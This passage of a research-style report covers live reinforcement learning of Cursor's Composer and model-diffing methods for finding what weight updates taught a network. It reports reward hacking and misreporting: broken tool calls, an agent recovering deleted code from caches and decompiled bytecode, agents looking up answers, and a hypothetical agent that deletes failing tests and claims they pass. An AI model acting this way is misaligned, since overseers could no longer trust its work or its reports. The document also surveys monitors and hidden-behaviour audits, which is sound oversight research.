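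Cursor discovered this problem through monitoring and published a chart of the percentage of responses in which Composer edited code. It then changed the reward function to stabilise the rate. One of Cursor's smaller test sets checks for unwanted edits, but it would have helped little because a model that asks too many questions would do well on it. The chart was useful because it tracked a basic part of Composer's job and people could interpret it without knowing the reward.

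### Do users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more to exploit, because any step between a user's reaction and the change in the weights can have a gap. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas with real users "each attempted reward hack essentially becomes a bug report", because they want working code and react badly when they don't get it.

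This is reasonable for faults that users notice and penalise. If Composer began writing code that didn't run, people would delete it and complain within minutes, and Cursor would train the next versions on their reactions. Real users are also more varied and demanding than simulated ones would be.

However, neither of the two published cases shows users exposing a fault in this way. People must have seen Composer's broken tool calls fail, but the pipeline discarded those examples, so any annoyance never reached the training program. In the other case, Cursor credits its monitoring and doesn't mention complaints. Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward truly captures what users want, a model that earns more of it is better by definition. That is correct, but both hacks were possible because the reward didn't do this.

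The argument fails for faults that users miss. Suppose Composer can write a database query in a short way that contains a security flaw or in a longer, safe way. Programmers keep 85% of the safe versions. They would keep 90% of the short versions if nobody noticed the flaw, but 2% of programmers notice it and reject the code, so the figure falls to 88%. The flawed version still earns more reward. Training would favour the safe version only if about 6% or more of programmers noticed the flaw.

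Feedback can also come too early to reflect a flaw. In March 2026, Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security flaw in that edit might cause trouble months later, after hundreds of further releases. Cursor expects to collect feedback less often as Composer takes on longer tasks, and Jackson and colleagues think the feedback will be clearer because users will judge a finished result. That should help catch incomplete work, but a finished program can still contain a flaw that nobody notices.

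Users may like a fault, as many did when GPT-4o flattered them. A coding agent could delete a failing test and report that all tests now pass. The programmer would probably keep the edit and not send a dissatisfied message, so both of Cursor's published measures of satisfaction would improve.

Cursor's other work also casts doubt on the claim that cheating goes unnoticed in simulation. In some of Composer 2.5's training tasks, Cursor removed a feature from a working program and asked the model to rebuild it. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model once found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover the name and inputs of a deleted function. Another time, it decompiled Java bytecode, the machine-readable form of a program, to reconstruct the programming interface of third-party software. Both tricks would have passed the automated tests, but Cursor found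 them with monitoring tools that use AI agents.

Someone who reads what a model did can therefore catch cheating that neither a test score nor a user's reaction would reveal. For live training, Cursor could take a random sample of edits that users had kept, have security specialists review them a few weeks later, and compare the results for different checkpoints. Cursor already has a smaller safeguard of this kind. In AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), an account of a conference talk, Cursor's Lee Robinson says that the company's engineers use the models all day and report failures. These engineers are probably better than most customers at recognising a bad edit, but they see only a small part of what Composer does.

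### What Cursor has published since March 2026

Cursor has said little about live training in its more recent accounts, and didn't mention it when announcing Composer 2.5 in May 2026. It instead emphasised simulation, with 25 times as many artificial tasks as Composer 2 had, and a new way of correcting individual mistakes. One failed tool call among hundreds of successful ones barely affects a session's final reward, so Cursor inserts a hint, such as a list of the available tools, just before the mistake. The hint makes the right call more likely, and Cursor then trains the model to give similar probabilities without it.

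In the interview, Cassano confirmed that Cursor was still updating a model every few hours from users' reactions and was trying to shorten the interval. Robinson's talk also describes a slower loop. Users' ratings and comments, and trials comparing checkpoints, help Cursor decide which tests and training tasks to create for the next major model. This loop is slow enough for people to examine a complaint before it affects training.

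Robinson also explains how models can cheat on the tests meant to catch bad checkpoints. During training for a new model, agents looked for solutions in a project's version history and searched the internet for published answers. Cursor now removes the history before each run and limits which websites the agents can reach. It draws most of the CursorBench tasks from its own private code, and Robinson says the company keeps that code out of the training data.

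He adds that Cursor uses smaller models derived from Composer 2.5 as judges and reward models for training its successors. This saves human effort, but like Kuaishou's reward model, such a judge may miss the same problems as the model it scores.

Cursor is building a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computing power. Jackson and colleagues also wrote that Cursor was exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. If 50 organisations each had a version that changed four times a day, Cursor would have 200 new checkpoints to test each day, and a fault might appear in only one of them.

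### Do other companies do the same?

No public account comparable to Cursor's seems to exist for another coding model, though other companies may train theirs the same way without saying so. Jain wrote in 2025 that most other providers of language models trained on fixed datasets or used paid labellers, and released a new model every few months. *Train What You Deploy* (2026), a paper on training a different coding agent, describes the dominant method for such models as reinforcement learning in an isolated environment, scored by tests or graders. Kuaishou's advertising system learns from live users by reinforcement learning, but it chooses between advertisements instead of writing code.

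There has been one public attempt to reproduce the Tab method. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how the team behind RLinf, a reinforcement learning framework, modified an open-source editor plugin to record whether a user accepted a suggestion within ten seconds. The team didn't have enough users to train on, so it used another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, to score each suggestion from 0 to 10. After training on about 3,000 examples, a model with 1.5 billion weights improved from 4.5 to 6.9. A model from the same family with 32 billion weights scored 6.5.

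This supports Cursor's claim that the method can work with one response per request. It is much weaker evidence that the method can learn from people, because DeepSeek's scores appear to have been both the reward and the final test. The small model may have learned to write better code, or only to write code that DeepSeek scores highly.

### No reported inspection between updates

Cursor doesn't mention inspecting a network's internal activity in its accounts of live training for Tab and Composer, and no other company appears to have reported doing so between live updates. Cursor supervises its models by monitoring test scores, users' reactions and the models' behaviour. During simulated training, its engineers noticed that Composer 2 had begun to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments and, at other times, to use only the terminal. They added rewards to discourage such habits, and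 Cursor doesn't report inspecting the network's internal activity in this case either.

Cursor does have an exact list of what changes in the weights. A full copy of the Composer 2 model takes up about a terabyte, so during training the company sends the computers that run the model only the changes from each training step. Dzhulgakov says these can be about 20 times smaller than the full model, because many weights stay the same in a single step. Cassano says Cursor uses the same technology for live updates. But the list contains only numbers, and nobody could tell from it that Composer had learned to ask too many questions. To find that out, researchers would need model diffing, which compares what two versions of a network do internally.

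Jackson and colleagues describe the broken tool calls as deliberate, but the behaviour alone doesn't show whether the network predicted failure before it produced each one. Engineers could have inspected the network for this by training a probe on ordinary sessions to predict whether a task would fail, then applying it just before the broken calls. High predicted failure rates would have supported Jackson and colleagues' explanation. The engineers would also have had to check the probe against each new checkpoint, and they would have had only about five hours to do so before the next one.

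## Comparing a network's internals before and after an update

To find out what a model learned from an update, which Cursor's list of changed weights doesn't show, researchers in model diffing run two versions of the network on the same text and compare their internal activity or predictions. The most direct way to test these methods is to train a known change into a model, then see whether a person or another model can identify the change when given both versions but not the training data.

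Most of these experiments use fine-tuning, which trains an already trained model further on a much smaller set of examples. An update from live feedback is also a small amount of extra training, but it usually covers many subjects at once.

### One dictionary for both versions

An engineer can compare the old and new versions of a network with a crosscoder, which learns a single dictionary of features for both. Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each version would produce two dictionaries, with no reliable way to match their entries. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) explains how crosscoders work and where they fail.

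Both versions process the same text x, and the researchers record their activity at the same layer, h_old and h_new. An encoder takes both records and gives each feature j a strength f_j, which is zero for most features on any one text. The two versions share this strength. But each feature has two decoder vectors, d_j,old and d_j,new, which are the patterns of activity that represent it in each version. The crosscoder rebuilds the two records by adding up the patterns of the active features:

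ĥ_old = Σ f_j d_j,old + b_old

ĥ_new = Σ f_j d_j,new + b_new

The b terms are constants. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder vectors to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖h_old − ĥ_old‖² + ‖h_new − ĥ_new‖² + λ Σ f_j (‖d_j,old‖ + ‖d_j,new‖)

The first two terms measure how badly the crosscoder rebuilds each record. The last term penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets how strongly. The bars around a vector stand for its length, or norm.

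If only the new version uses a feature, the feature's old decoder vector is no help in rebuilding the old record, so training should shrink it to nothing. Researchers therefore compare the two lengths:

Δ_j = ½ (1 + (‖d_j,new‖ − ‖d_j,old‖) / max(‖d_j,new‖, ‖d_j,old‖))

Minder and colleagues count a feature as new if Δ is between 0.9 and 1, as old (present only before the update) if between 0 and 0.1, and as shared if between 0.4 and 0.6.

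For example, suppose the activity is only two numbers. On a refund request written in French, the old version's activity is (3, 0) and the new version's is (3, 2). The crosscoder can rebuild both with two features, each at strength 1. The French feature has the pattern (3, 0) in both versions, so its Δ is 0.5. The refund feature has the pattern (0, 0) in the old version and (0, 2) in the new one, so its Δ is 1. If a third feature, for rhyme, had a pattern of length 4 before the update and 0.2 after it, its Δ would be 0.025. An engineer would conclude that the update taught the model something about refunds and almost removed the rhyme feature.

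### Why shared features can look new

That conclusion could be wrong, because the penalty can produce a Δ of 1 for a feature that the old version already had. Suppose a feature contributes 1.6 to the new version's activity and 0.4 to the old version's, and λ is 1. Leaving it out of the old reconstruction adds an error of 0.4² = 0.16, while including it in full adds a penalty of 0.4, so training leaves it out. Leaving it out of the new reconstruction would add an error of 1.6² = 2.56, which is more than the penalty of 1.6 for including it in full, so training keeps it. The feature then looks new even though the old version had it at a quarter of the strength. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

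They also describe latent decoupling, in which the dictionary represents one concept with a separate entry for each version. If the concept has a pattern of length 2 in both versions, a single shared entry of strength 1 adds a penalty of 2 + 2 = 4. Two separate entries add the same 4, so the penalty does not favor the shared entry. The engineer would see one feature disappear and another appear, although the concept had not changed. Minder and colleagues found pairs like this in a real crosscoder, with patterns that pointed in exactly the same direction.

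To detect these errors, they calculate what multiple of a supposedly new feature's pattern best fits the old version's activity, do the same for the new version, and divide the first multiple by the second. A result near 0 means the feature is new, and one near 1 means it is equally present in both versions. In the shrinkage example the result is 0.4/1.6 = 0.25. They detect shrinkage by repeating the calculation on the part of the old activity that the crosscoder failed to rebuild, and decoupling by repeating it on the part that the crosscoder did rebuild.

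Their correction, a new type of crosscoder called BatchTopK, replaces the penalty with a fixed limit. It keeps only the strongest features in each batch of texts, up to an average of k per text. Long decoder vectors no longer add to the loss, so the loss no longer pushes weak ones to zero. A concept split into two features counts twice toward the limit, which discourages decoupling.

Minder and colleagues tried both types of crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, comparing the base version with the chat version. The original crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as new in the chat version, but most of them failed the check. Most of the features that the BatchTopK crosscoder labelled as new passed. An engineer who trusted the original labels would mostly have been studying features that the base model already had.

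Nobody has a true list of what chat training added to Gemma, so the team also tested whether the features affected the model's predictions. They took the base model's activity in the middle of the network, added a chosen set of chat features, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. If those features represent what chat training added, the predictions should move closer to the chat model's own. The team ranked the same number of features from each crosscoder by Δ. For BatchTopK, adding the top half closed 50% of the gap at the start of an answer, while adding the bottom half closed only 6%. For the original crosscoder, the features with the highest Δ closed no more of the gap than the others.

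Even the corrected crosscoder missed much of the difference between the two networks. Adding all its features closed 78% of the gap at the start of an answer but only 59% over whole answers. Over whole answers, the activity it couldn't rebuild contained at least as much of the difference as its features did. That activity could easily include something important that an update taught the network, and no feature would identify it.

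The features it did find would be useful to a supervisor. One responded to questions about the model's own experiences, with a strength of 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?" Others responded to false statements by the user, to harmful requests and to particular reasons for refusing. But a crosscoder can't distinguish a feature that training created from an existing one that now responds to different inputs. If an update made a refusal feature stop responding to one kind of dangerous request, the feature might still have the same pattern in both versions and count as shared.

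In principle, a crosscoder could have a decoder vector for each feature at each of many checkpoints, and changes in the vectors' lengths would show when a feature grew or faded. Minder and colleagues compared only two versions at a time, so their results don't show whether this would work for hundreds of small updates or whether the false alarms would accumulate. A team at Anthropic proposed another approach in 2024, which starts with a sparse autoencoder for the old version, trains it further on the new one, and tracks which features change.

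### Finding a planted change

Several of the same researchers examined 33 models whose extra training was on record, so the correct answers were known (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*). Twenty had learned false facts, such as wrong advice about baking cakes, from artificial documents. Six had trained on bad medical, sporting or financial advice, six had learned to play a guessing game about a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

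Their method is much simpler than a crosscoder. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 random web texts and calculated the average difference in activity at each of the first five tokens:

δ = average of (h_new − h_old)

The web texts were unrelated to the extra training, but the researchers could still identify the subject of that training from δ. They inserted δ into the model's processing of a short prompt and recorded which words the model predicted. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". When they added a multiple of δ to the model's activity as it wrote and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about high-growth stocks.

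The researchers gave these results to GPT-5, which could also ask both versions five questions. It identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the models, missing three. Without the internal results, it identified the subject for only 39%, even with 50 questions. It did worse on fine details, scoring at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models with the internal results and 1% without them.

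However, these changes were unusually easy to find. Every training example for a given model shared a subject, so the model could reduce its training error by always representing that subject, even when processing unrelated text. The team confirmed this by removing the difference from three models. All three became worse at predicting their training documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

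Mixing ordinary text into the training weakened the traces considerably, even at one part ordinary text to ten parts false documents. With equal parts, GPT-5's average score never rose above 2 out of 5. Two of the three models in this experiment still learned the false facts with only a modest loss, so the method missed a real change. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

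A live update resembles mixed training more than narrow training. The activity difference might reveal an update dominated by one kind of example, perhaps because a logging fault had repeated it thousands of times. The difference would be a poor way to find a small harmful change in behavior when the same update also taught the model many useful things.

### Comparing scores instead of activity

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, did better on mixed training without looking inside the network. Before a language model chooses its next token, it gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. For each token v after a text x, the researchers subtract the old model's score from the new one's:

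Δ_v(x) = ℓ_new,v(x) − ℓ_old,v(x)

They do this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each position they list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then count how often each token appears across these lists.

Suppose an update raises the score for "goblin" by 2 in every context. The word's probability rises about sevenfold, since e² is 7.4. If that probability started at one in a million, engineers would have to read millions of tokens of output to notice the change. But the method doesn't require the model to write the word, so "goblin" might appear near the top of the list at almost every position.

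Kocher and colleagues' method found more relevant words than the activity-difference method at every mixture they tried, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning text. They then examined a model with 70 billion weights that another team had trained to hold and conceal 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as that they like chocolate in any recipe. Human auditors had struggled with an earlier model of this kind, and some teams failed after tens of hours of work.

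A single pass of Diff Mining produced words related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, including "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and the names of several chemical elements. This is impressive, but Kocher and colleagues could compare the words with a list of the right answers. A supervisor without that list who saw "chocolate" and "aluminum" would know what to ask the model about, but not what was wrong with it. The results also depended on the choice of texts. Words for colours came up only when the texts were Spanish or multilingual, because the related belief concerned answers in Spanish.

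Other researchers compare only what the two versions write. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, sent 1,000 real user prompts to each pair of models and compared the answers in two ways. In the first, a language model described how each pair of answers differed and grouped the descriptions. In the second, a separate model with a sparse autoencoder processed the answers, and the researchers looked for features more common in one version's writing. Both methods identified a model that had trained on risky financial advice, although harmful advice appeared in only 3.4% of answers.

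Both methods failed on a Gemma model that another team had trained to assume its user was a woman. They detected shorter, less detailed answers, which were a real change but only a side effect of the training. When the researchers looked into the failure, they found that the assumption never showed in the answers to these prompts, so no method using only those answers could have detected it. This failure is the strongest case for internal inspection in these experiments, though Kempf and colleagues say only that inspection could plausibly have found the assumption, and they don't report trying it.

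### Measuring a named trait

A supervisor who already knows what to worry about can use a persona vector, which represents a trait such as flattery as a direction in a model's activity. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers can extract one automatically from a written description of the trait. They collect answers that show the trait and answers that don't, average the activity for each group, and subtract:

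v = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

To check an update, an engineer could run both versions on the same prompts and measure how far the average activity moved in this direction:

shift = (h_new − h_old)·v / ‖v‖

Suppose v is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. If the average activity moves by (0.6, 0.8), the shift is (1.8 + 3.2)/5 = 1. If it moves by (0.8, −0.6), the shift is 0, although the activity has changed by the same amount. The measure therefore excludes changes unrelated to the trait, which would help when an update has taught the model many things.

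A shift is only indirect evidence about behaviour, so a large one would be a good reason to test the model for that trait before releasing it. Engineers can also suppress the trait without retraining by subtracting some of the vector from the model's activity.

### Training a model to describe its own changes

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, tried to get plain-English descriptions of changes to a language model's weights. They made 4,760 small sets of weight changes, each of which made the model refer to a particular topic, such as professional basketball, but only when the user's message began with the right three-digit code. They used 4,660 of these sets to train an adapter so that, with it attached, the altered model would name its hidden topic when asked "What topic were you trained on?"

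On the 100 sets the researchers had held back, the answers scored 4.76 out of 5 on average. The altered model scored 1.21 when asked directly, without the adapter. Another model that guessed the topic from the answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter also worked when an invisible character replaced the code, scoring 4.66 or 4.58 depending on where the character appeared, so it had learned something more general than recognising a three-digit code.

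But the hidden-topic adapter hadn't learned to describe changes in general. Goel and colleagues trained another adapter to recover the headline behind a set of 100 similar news stories, and it also did well on examples like those it had trained on. Each adapter was almost useless for the other's task. Accuracy also dropped for one of the two models when the changes affected all the weights instead of a small added set, and Cursor's live training adjusts all the weights. Every altered model in the hidden-topic test had a hidden topic, so the scores don't measure how often the adapter would falsely report one after a harmless update.

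Two later methods are intended for behaviour that appears only under rare conditions. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) trains a trusted model to reproduce the suspect model's activity on a small set of harmless texts, then measures the remaining difference on other prompts. The trusted model learns the ordinary changes but not the hidden behaviour, so a large remaining difference is a warning. This could suit live updates, where most changes are ordinary and the previous checkpoint could serve as the trusted model, though the prompts would still have to include something that triggers the behaviour.

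*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to avoid that requirement. Auditors fine-tune a limited number of the suspect model's parameters on a small, fixed set of examples, which reveals the hidden behaviour even though they don't know what normally triggers it. The experiments took place in controlled settings, and the method still needs to be compared with other auditing methods.

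### What happens to features when a network forgets

Model diffing can also show what an update removed. Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, trained a small image network on one set of categories and then on others. They tried four training methods. One was ordinary training with no protection against forgetting. Learning without Forgetting keeps the network's answers close to its earlier ones, DER++ replays stored examples, and Elastic Weight Consolidation discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. In one experiment, the network learned five categories and then another five. Its accuracy on the original five changed as follows:

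| Training method | Before learning the new categories | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.3% | 66.9% |
| DER++ | 93.4% | 85.6% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| Elastic Weight Consolidation | 72.3% | 46.1% |

To find the cause of these losses, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the network before it learned the new categories. They then applied the same autoencoder to the updated network, using images from the original categories. Many features no longer activated. From that evidence alone, an engineer would conclude that the network had lost them.

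The researchers then fitted a linear translation from the new version's activity, h_new, to the old version's:

h_old ≈ W h_new + b

Here W is a table of numbers and b is a list of constants. Suppose the old network represented fur with activity (1, 0) and wheels with (0, 1), and training swapped the two patterns. A probe that detects fur by measuring the first number would now respond to wheels, even though the network still distinguishes the two. A W that swaps the numbers back would make the probe work again.

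Translation restored many of the missing features and most of the probes' lost accuracy. In one experiment with Learning without Forgetting, it left almost no features missing. The researchers then trained new classifiers to detect the features that were still missing, and found that none had become completely undetectable. But this standard is generous, since a feature counted as detectable if a classifier correctly found it in even one image. Some features had become much harder to detect than others.

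In a longer experiment with ten sets of categories, more features went missing and translation became less effective as training continued, for both ordinary training and DER++. These two methods differ greatly in how well the network keeps its accuracy, so good test scores don't guarantee that its internal features stay easy to read.

### How long a probe stays accurate

These results can help an engineer interpret a probe that stops responding after an update. The engineer can run a set of old inputs through both checkpoints, fit a linear translation between them and apply the probe again. If the probe recovers, the network probably still represents the property, but with a different pattern. If it doesn't, the property may be gone, or its representation may have changed in a way that the translation can't undo. In the ten-task experiment, untranslated probes for the first categories soon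 became almost useless under ordinary training.

It's uncertain how quickly the same thing would happen in a language model. The image network was small, and each round of training taught it entirely new categories, which is a bigger change than a few hours of feedback on code. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* cites earlier work in which some directions that control behaviour stayed the same between a base model and its chat version. A probe that used one of those directions might keep working through many updates, but an engineer would have to test it on fresh labelled examples to know. A translation fitted to everyday requests may also be inaccurate for rare and dangerous ones.

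### A robot monitor that keeps learning

Another way to deal with ageing is to let the monitor learn too. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for robots whose networks choose actions from camera images and spoken or written instructions. The monitor uses the network's internal activity to predict whether the robot's current attempt will fail. A frozen monitor became unreliable when conditions changed, so the researchers designed one that updates after every attempt.

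The robot's own network doesn't learn during use in these experiments. In simulation, the researchers changed the lighting, the objects, the camera position and the wear on the robot. For real robots, they replayed 434 recorded attempts and, at certain points, switched to a different task and a different fine-tuned checkpoint without signaling the change to the monitor. This tested the monitor on new weights, but only when one frozen version replaced another.

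Only the monitor's last layer, or readout, learns. It multiplies each of 130 inputs by its own weight and adds the results to get a risk score. After each attempt, a formula finds the weights that best fit all the outcomes so far while staying close to the original ones. For example, suppose there is only one weight, originally 0.2, and its input is always 1, so the original risk score is 20%. If the original weight counts as much as ten attempts, six failures in ten new attempts raise it to (6 + 10 × 0.2)/20 = 0.4, and sixty failures in a hundred raise it to (60 + 10 × 0.2)/110 = 0.56. The monitor therefore changes little while it has few outcomes to learn from, and later depends mainly on recent experience with the robot.

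Jadhav and colleagues measured how often a monitor gave a failed attempt a higher score than a successful attempt at the same task. Guessing would achieve 0.5. These are the results on the recorded attempts after a switch:

| Robot model | Frozen monitor | Monitor fully retrained after the switch | Monitor with updated readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| π0.5 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
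| π0 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| MolmoAct 2 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

The updated monitor scored highest in every case, although a score of 0.62 to 0.69 still means many wrong rankings. It also took time to improve after a switch. In the first ten attempts, both it and the frozen monitor scored 0.53, but by attempts 21 to 30 it scored 0.71 and the frozen monitor 0.51. If the robot's network changed every ten attempts, the updated monitor might never have time to adapt.

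Learning also made the monitor worse on the original task, where nothing had changed. Its average score was 0.56, compared with 0.62 for the frozen monitor. In simulation, the learning monitor beat the frozen one on four of five sets of tests, by between 0.02 and 0.05, and showed no clear difference on the fifth.

The program updates the alarm threshold separately, and only after a successful attempt, because an alarm can be false only if the robot succeeds. It raises the threshold by 0.045 after a false alarm and lowers it by 0.005 after a success without one. These adjustments balance out when 10% of successful attempts set off a false alarm, which is the target rate. In simulation, the actual rate was 8% to 9%, but it rose to 19% to 37% when the lighting and the objects changed together. Updating the threshold after failures as well nearly eliminated false alarms, but the monitor then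 caught only 29% of failures instead of 94%.

A monitor that learns could go wrong like any other learning system, but this one is easier to supervise than most. Only 130 of its weights change, a known formula sets them, and engineers can always restore the original readout. However, someone must correctly record whether each attempt succeeded, which is possible for a robot putting a cup on a shelf but much harder for a chatbot or a coding model. Developers also have to be careful about using a monitor's score as a training signal, because training a network against a monitor can make the monitor less reliable.

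### Fitting the work into a few hours

The simplest methods are quick enough for a five-hour update cycle. Diff Mining's usual settings require 30,000 predictions from each version, and the activity-difference method uses 50,000 tokens. Cursor collects billions of tokens in each cycle, so either comparison would add very little computing. The robot monitor takes about two milliseconds each time the robot's network chooses its next actions. Filus and colleagues' method averaged about 204 seconds on one graphics card for an example task, but their image network was far smaller than a language model.

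Crosscoders are harder to fit into an update process. Kocher and colleagues call them computationally prohibitive, and Minder and colleagues used 50 million tokens just to check which features were really new. Goel and colleagues' method needs thousands of altered models before it can describe its first update. After that, each query takes seconds, but a company would have to find out how far the model's weights could move from their starting values before the method's adapter stopped working.

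The time people need to interpret the results may be a bigger limit than computing time. If Diff Mining produces 100 words for each update and a company releases four updates a day, engineers have 400 words a day to consider. Most will reflect harmless changes, such as a new programming library becoming popular. A few would also look unusual by chance, as with Google's performance charts. The engineers could first run the method on many updates they believed to be harmless, and then look only at words that rose much more than usual.

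None of these studies applied its method to a production model that was still learning from its users. Kempf and colleagues came closest. They compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a publicly available Google model, and found changes that Google hadn't documented. The share of answers containing tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share containing formatted equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. But both versions were frozen releases, and the researchers could see only the models' answers.

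Kocher and colleagues also cite a section on logit diff amplification in Anthropic's 2025 safety document for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This method exaggerates the difference between two models' scores while the new model generates text, so that rare behaviors appear more often. This indicates that the documentation for at least one major release covers model diffing, though that model was also frozen.

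A company with a live pipeline could test these methods without putting users at risk. Its engineers could train a private copy of the next checkpoint on the day's data with a harmless oddity mixed in, then ask colleagues who didn't know about it to find the change before the next release. Repeating this with different oddities, and sometimes with none, would show how often the colleagues missed a real change and how often they reported one that wasn't there.

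## Networks that change their own weights during use

Cursor's engineers always know which version of Composer people are using, because everyone gets the same checkpoint until the next one replaces it. If a network instead learns while each person uses it, every user may end up with different weights, none of which existed when the developer ran its tests. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) similarly contrasts a chatbot that its maker retrains every hour, which is still identical for everyone at any given moment, with human brains, each of which learns from one life.

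In the talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Stephanie Chan asks her audience to consider a future in which every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute. That would produce 720,000 new versions a day. Someone testing one version per second without a break would get through 12% of them. Finding a fault in one company's model would also reveal little about the other 499.

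### A model that writes its own training material

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system built at MIT in which a language model prepares its own updates. In one experiment, the model reads a short passage and writes a list of facts that follow from it. A training program adjusts the model's weights using this list, then tests the updated model on the passage without showing it the text.

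One round looks like this:

SE ~ p_θ(· | C)

θ′ = SFT(θ, SE)

r = 1 if θ′ does better on the questions than θ, otherwise 0

C is the passage, θ the current weights, and SE the "self-edit", which here means the notes. SFT is supervised fine-tuning, or ordinary training on examples, and r is the reward. This inner loop teaches the model about one passage. An outer loop teaches it to write better notes, by training it on the self-edits that earned a reward. In the passage experiment, the researchers tried five sets of notes for each passage and kept only the best. After two rounds, the model, which has seven billion weights, answered this share of questions correctly without seeing the text:

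| What the model trained on | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own notes, before reward training | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a larger model | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Its own notes, after reward training | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Some of this improvement may come from the model writing more. When the researchers asked the original model for a "long list" of facts, its notes raised accuracy to 49.3% without any reward training. Two rounds of reward training helped with all five instructions they tried, by 2.5 to 11.4 percentage points depending on the instruction.

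The puzzle results are weaker evidence, although they look more dramatic. The puzzles come from ARC, where the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. The self-edit was a settings file instead of notes, and it specified how to make extra examples by rotating or flipping the grids, how fast to learn and how many times to repeat the data. A small model with one billion weights used these settings to train on each puzzle's examples before answering. It succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% before reward training and 0% when it didn't update its weights.

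The researchers tested the model on only eight puzzles, which they chose because it could solve them with good settings. It made five attempts at each, so 72.5% means 29 successes out of 40. If two puzzles had gone from always solved to never solved, the score would have dropped by 25 points. A hand-designed configuration solved all eight. The experiment shows that a model can learn to choose workable settings for its own training, but not how many ARC puzzles it could solve in general.

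Zweiger and colleagues also tested the effect of repeated updates. They gave the model a series of passages, updated it after each one, and retested it on all the earlier ones. Its accuracy on earlier passages declined gradually over eight updates but didn't collapse. They used no protection against forgetting, and Chan considers the problem less serious for large models because they have more spare capacity and can replay old data. But eight updates is very few for a system that might learn every day.

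A supervisor could read SEAL's notes before the update and reject them. That would catch a false statement, but it wouldn't show everything the model would learn from the notes. A playful answer about goblins similarly looked harmless among OpenAI's training examples. The reward also depends on questions with known answers, and everyday requests don't come with those. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions, but if it misunderstood the passage, its notes and questions might contain the same mistake, and the update would pass.

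People keep control of the update procedure. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up study, notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that rewrites the software around the model. In both studies, however, the model supplies only training data and settings, and a fixed procedure carries out the update.

### Learning while reading

Tandon and colleagues' method, TTT-E2E, updates a language model's weights as it reads. A standard model looks back at every earlier token before predicting the next one, which becomes expensive for long texts. Theirs looks back at only the last 8,000 or so and stores the gist of everything earlier in its weights. The basic rule is

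W_t = W_(t−1) − η∇ℓ_t(W_(t−1))

Here ℓ_t measures how badly the model predicted token t, the gradient ∇ℓ_t is the direction of weight change that increases this error fastest, and η is the learning rate.

A simple example is a model with one weight, W, that predicts each number in a sequence as W times the previous one. W starts at 1, the learning rate is 0.05 and the loss is half the squared error. One user gives the model 2, 4, 8. W rises to 1.2 after the 4 and to 1.84 after the 8, so the model predicts 14.7 next. Another user gives an identical copy 4, 2, 1, and W falls to 0.58. Although both copies started from the same tested checkpoint, they now make different predictions for what follows any nonzero number.

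The real method updates the weights after about every 1,000 tokens, so a text of 128,000 tokens changes them 128 times. It changes only certain layers in the last quarter of the network. The researchers placed a second, fixed layer next to each of these as "safe" storage for what the model learned before release. They also trained the starting weights to perform well after such updates. In their experiments, the weights go back to these starting values for each new document.

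With three billion weights, the model predicted the next token slightly better than a standard model at every length tested, and processed 128,000 tokens 2.7 times as fast. But it was poor at remembering exact details. When the researchers hid a passkey in a 128,000-token text, the standard model retrieved it 99% of the time and their model 6%. Training was also 3.4 times slower on texts of 8,000 tokens.

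The first three-quarters of the network doesn't change during use, which would help a supervisor because a probe there should stay accurate, although it couldn't detect what the later layers had learned. The fixed layers protect stored knowledge, but the answer also depends on the layers that change. The model also trains on its own writing once it has produced enough, which raises the concern that a mistake could reinforce itself. The researchers read about 20 samples of the generated text and found them reasonable, but this is a weak test for that problem. Their models hadn't had the later training that teaches a chatbot to refuse requests, so the experiments don't show whether a model with that training would still refuse after 128 updates.

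### How far this has reached products

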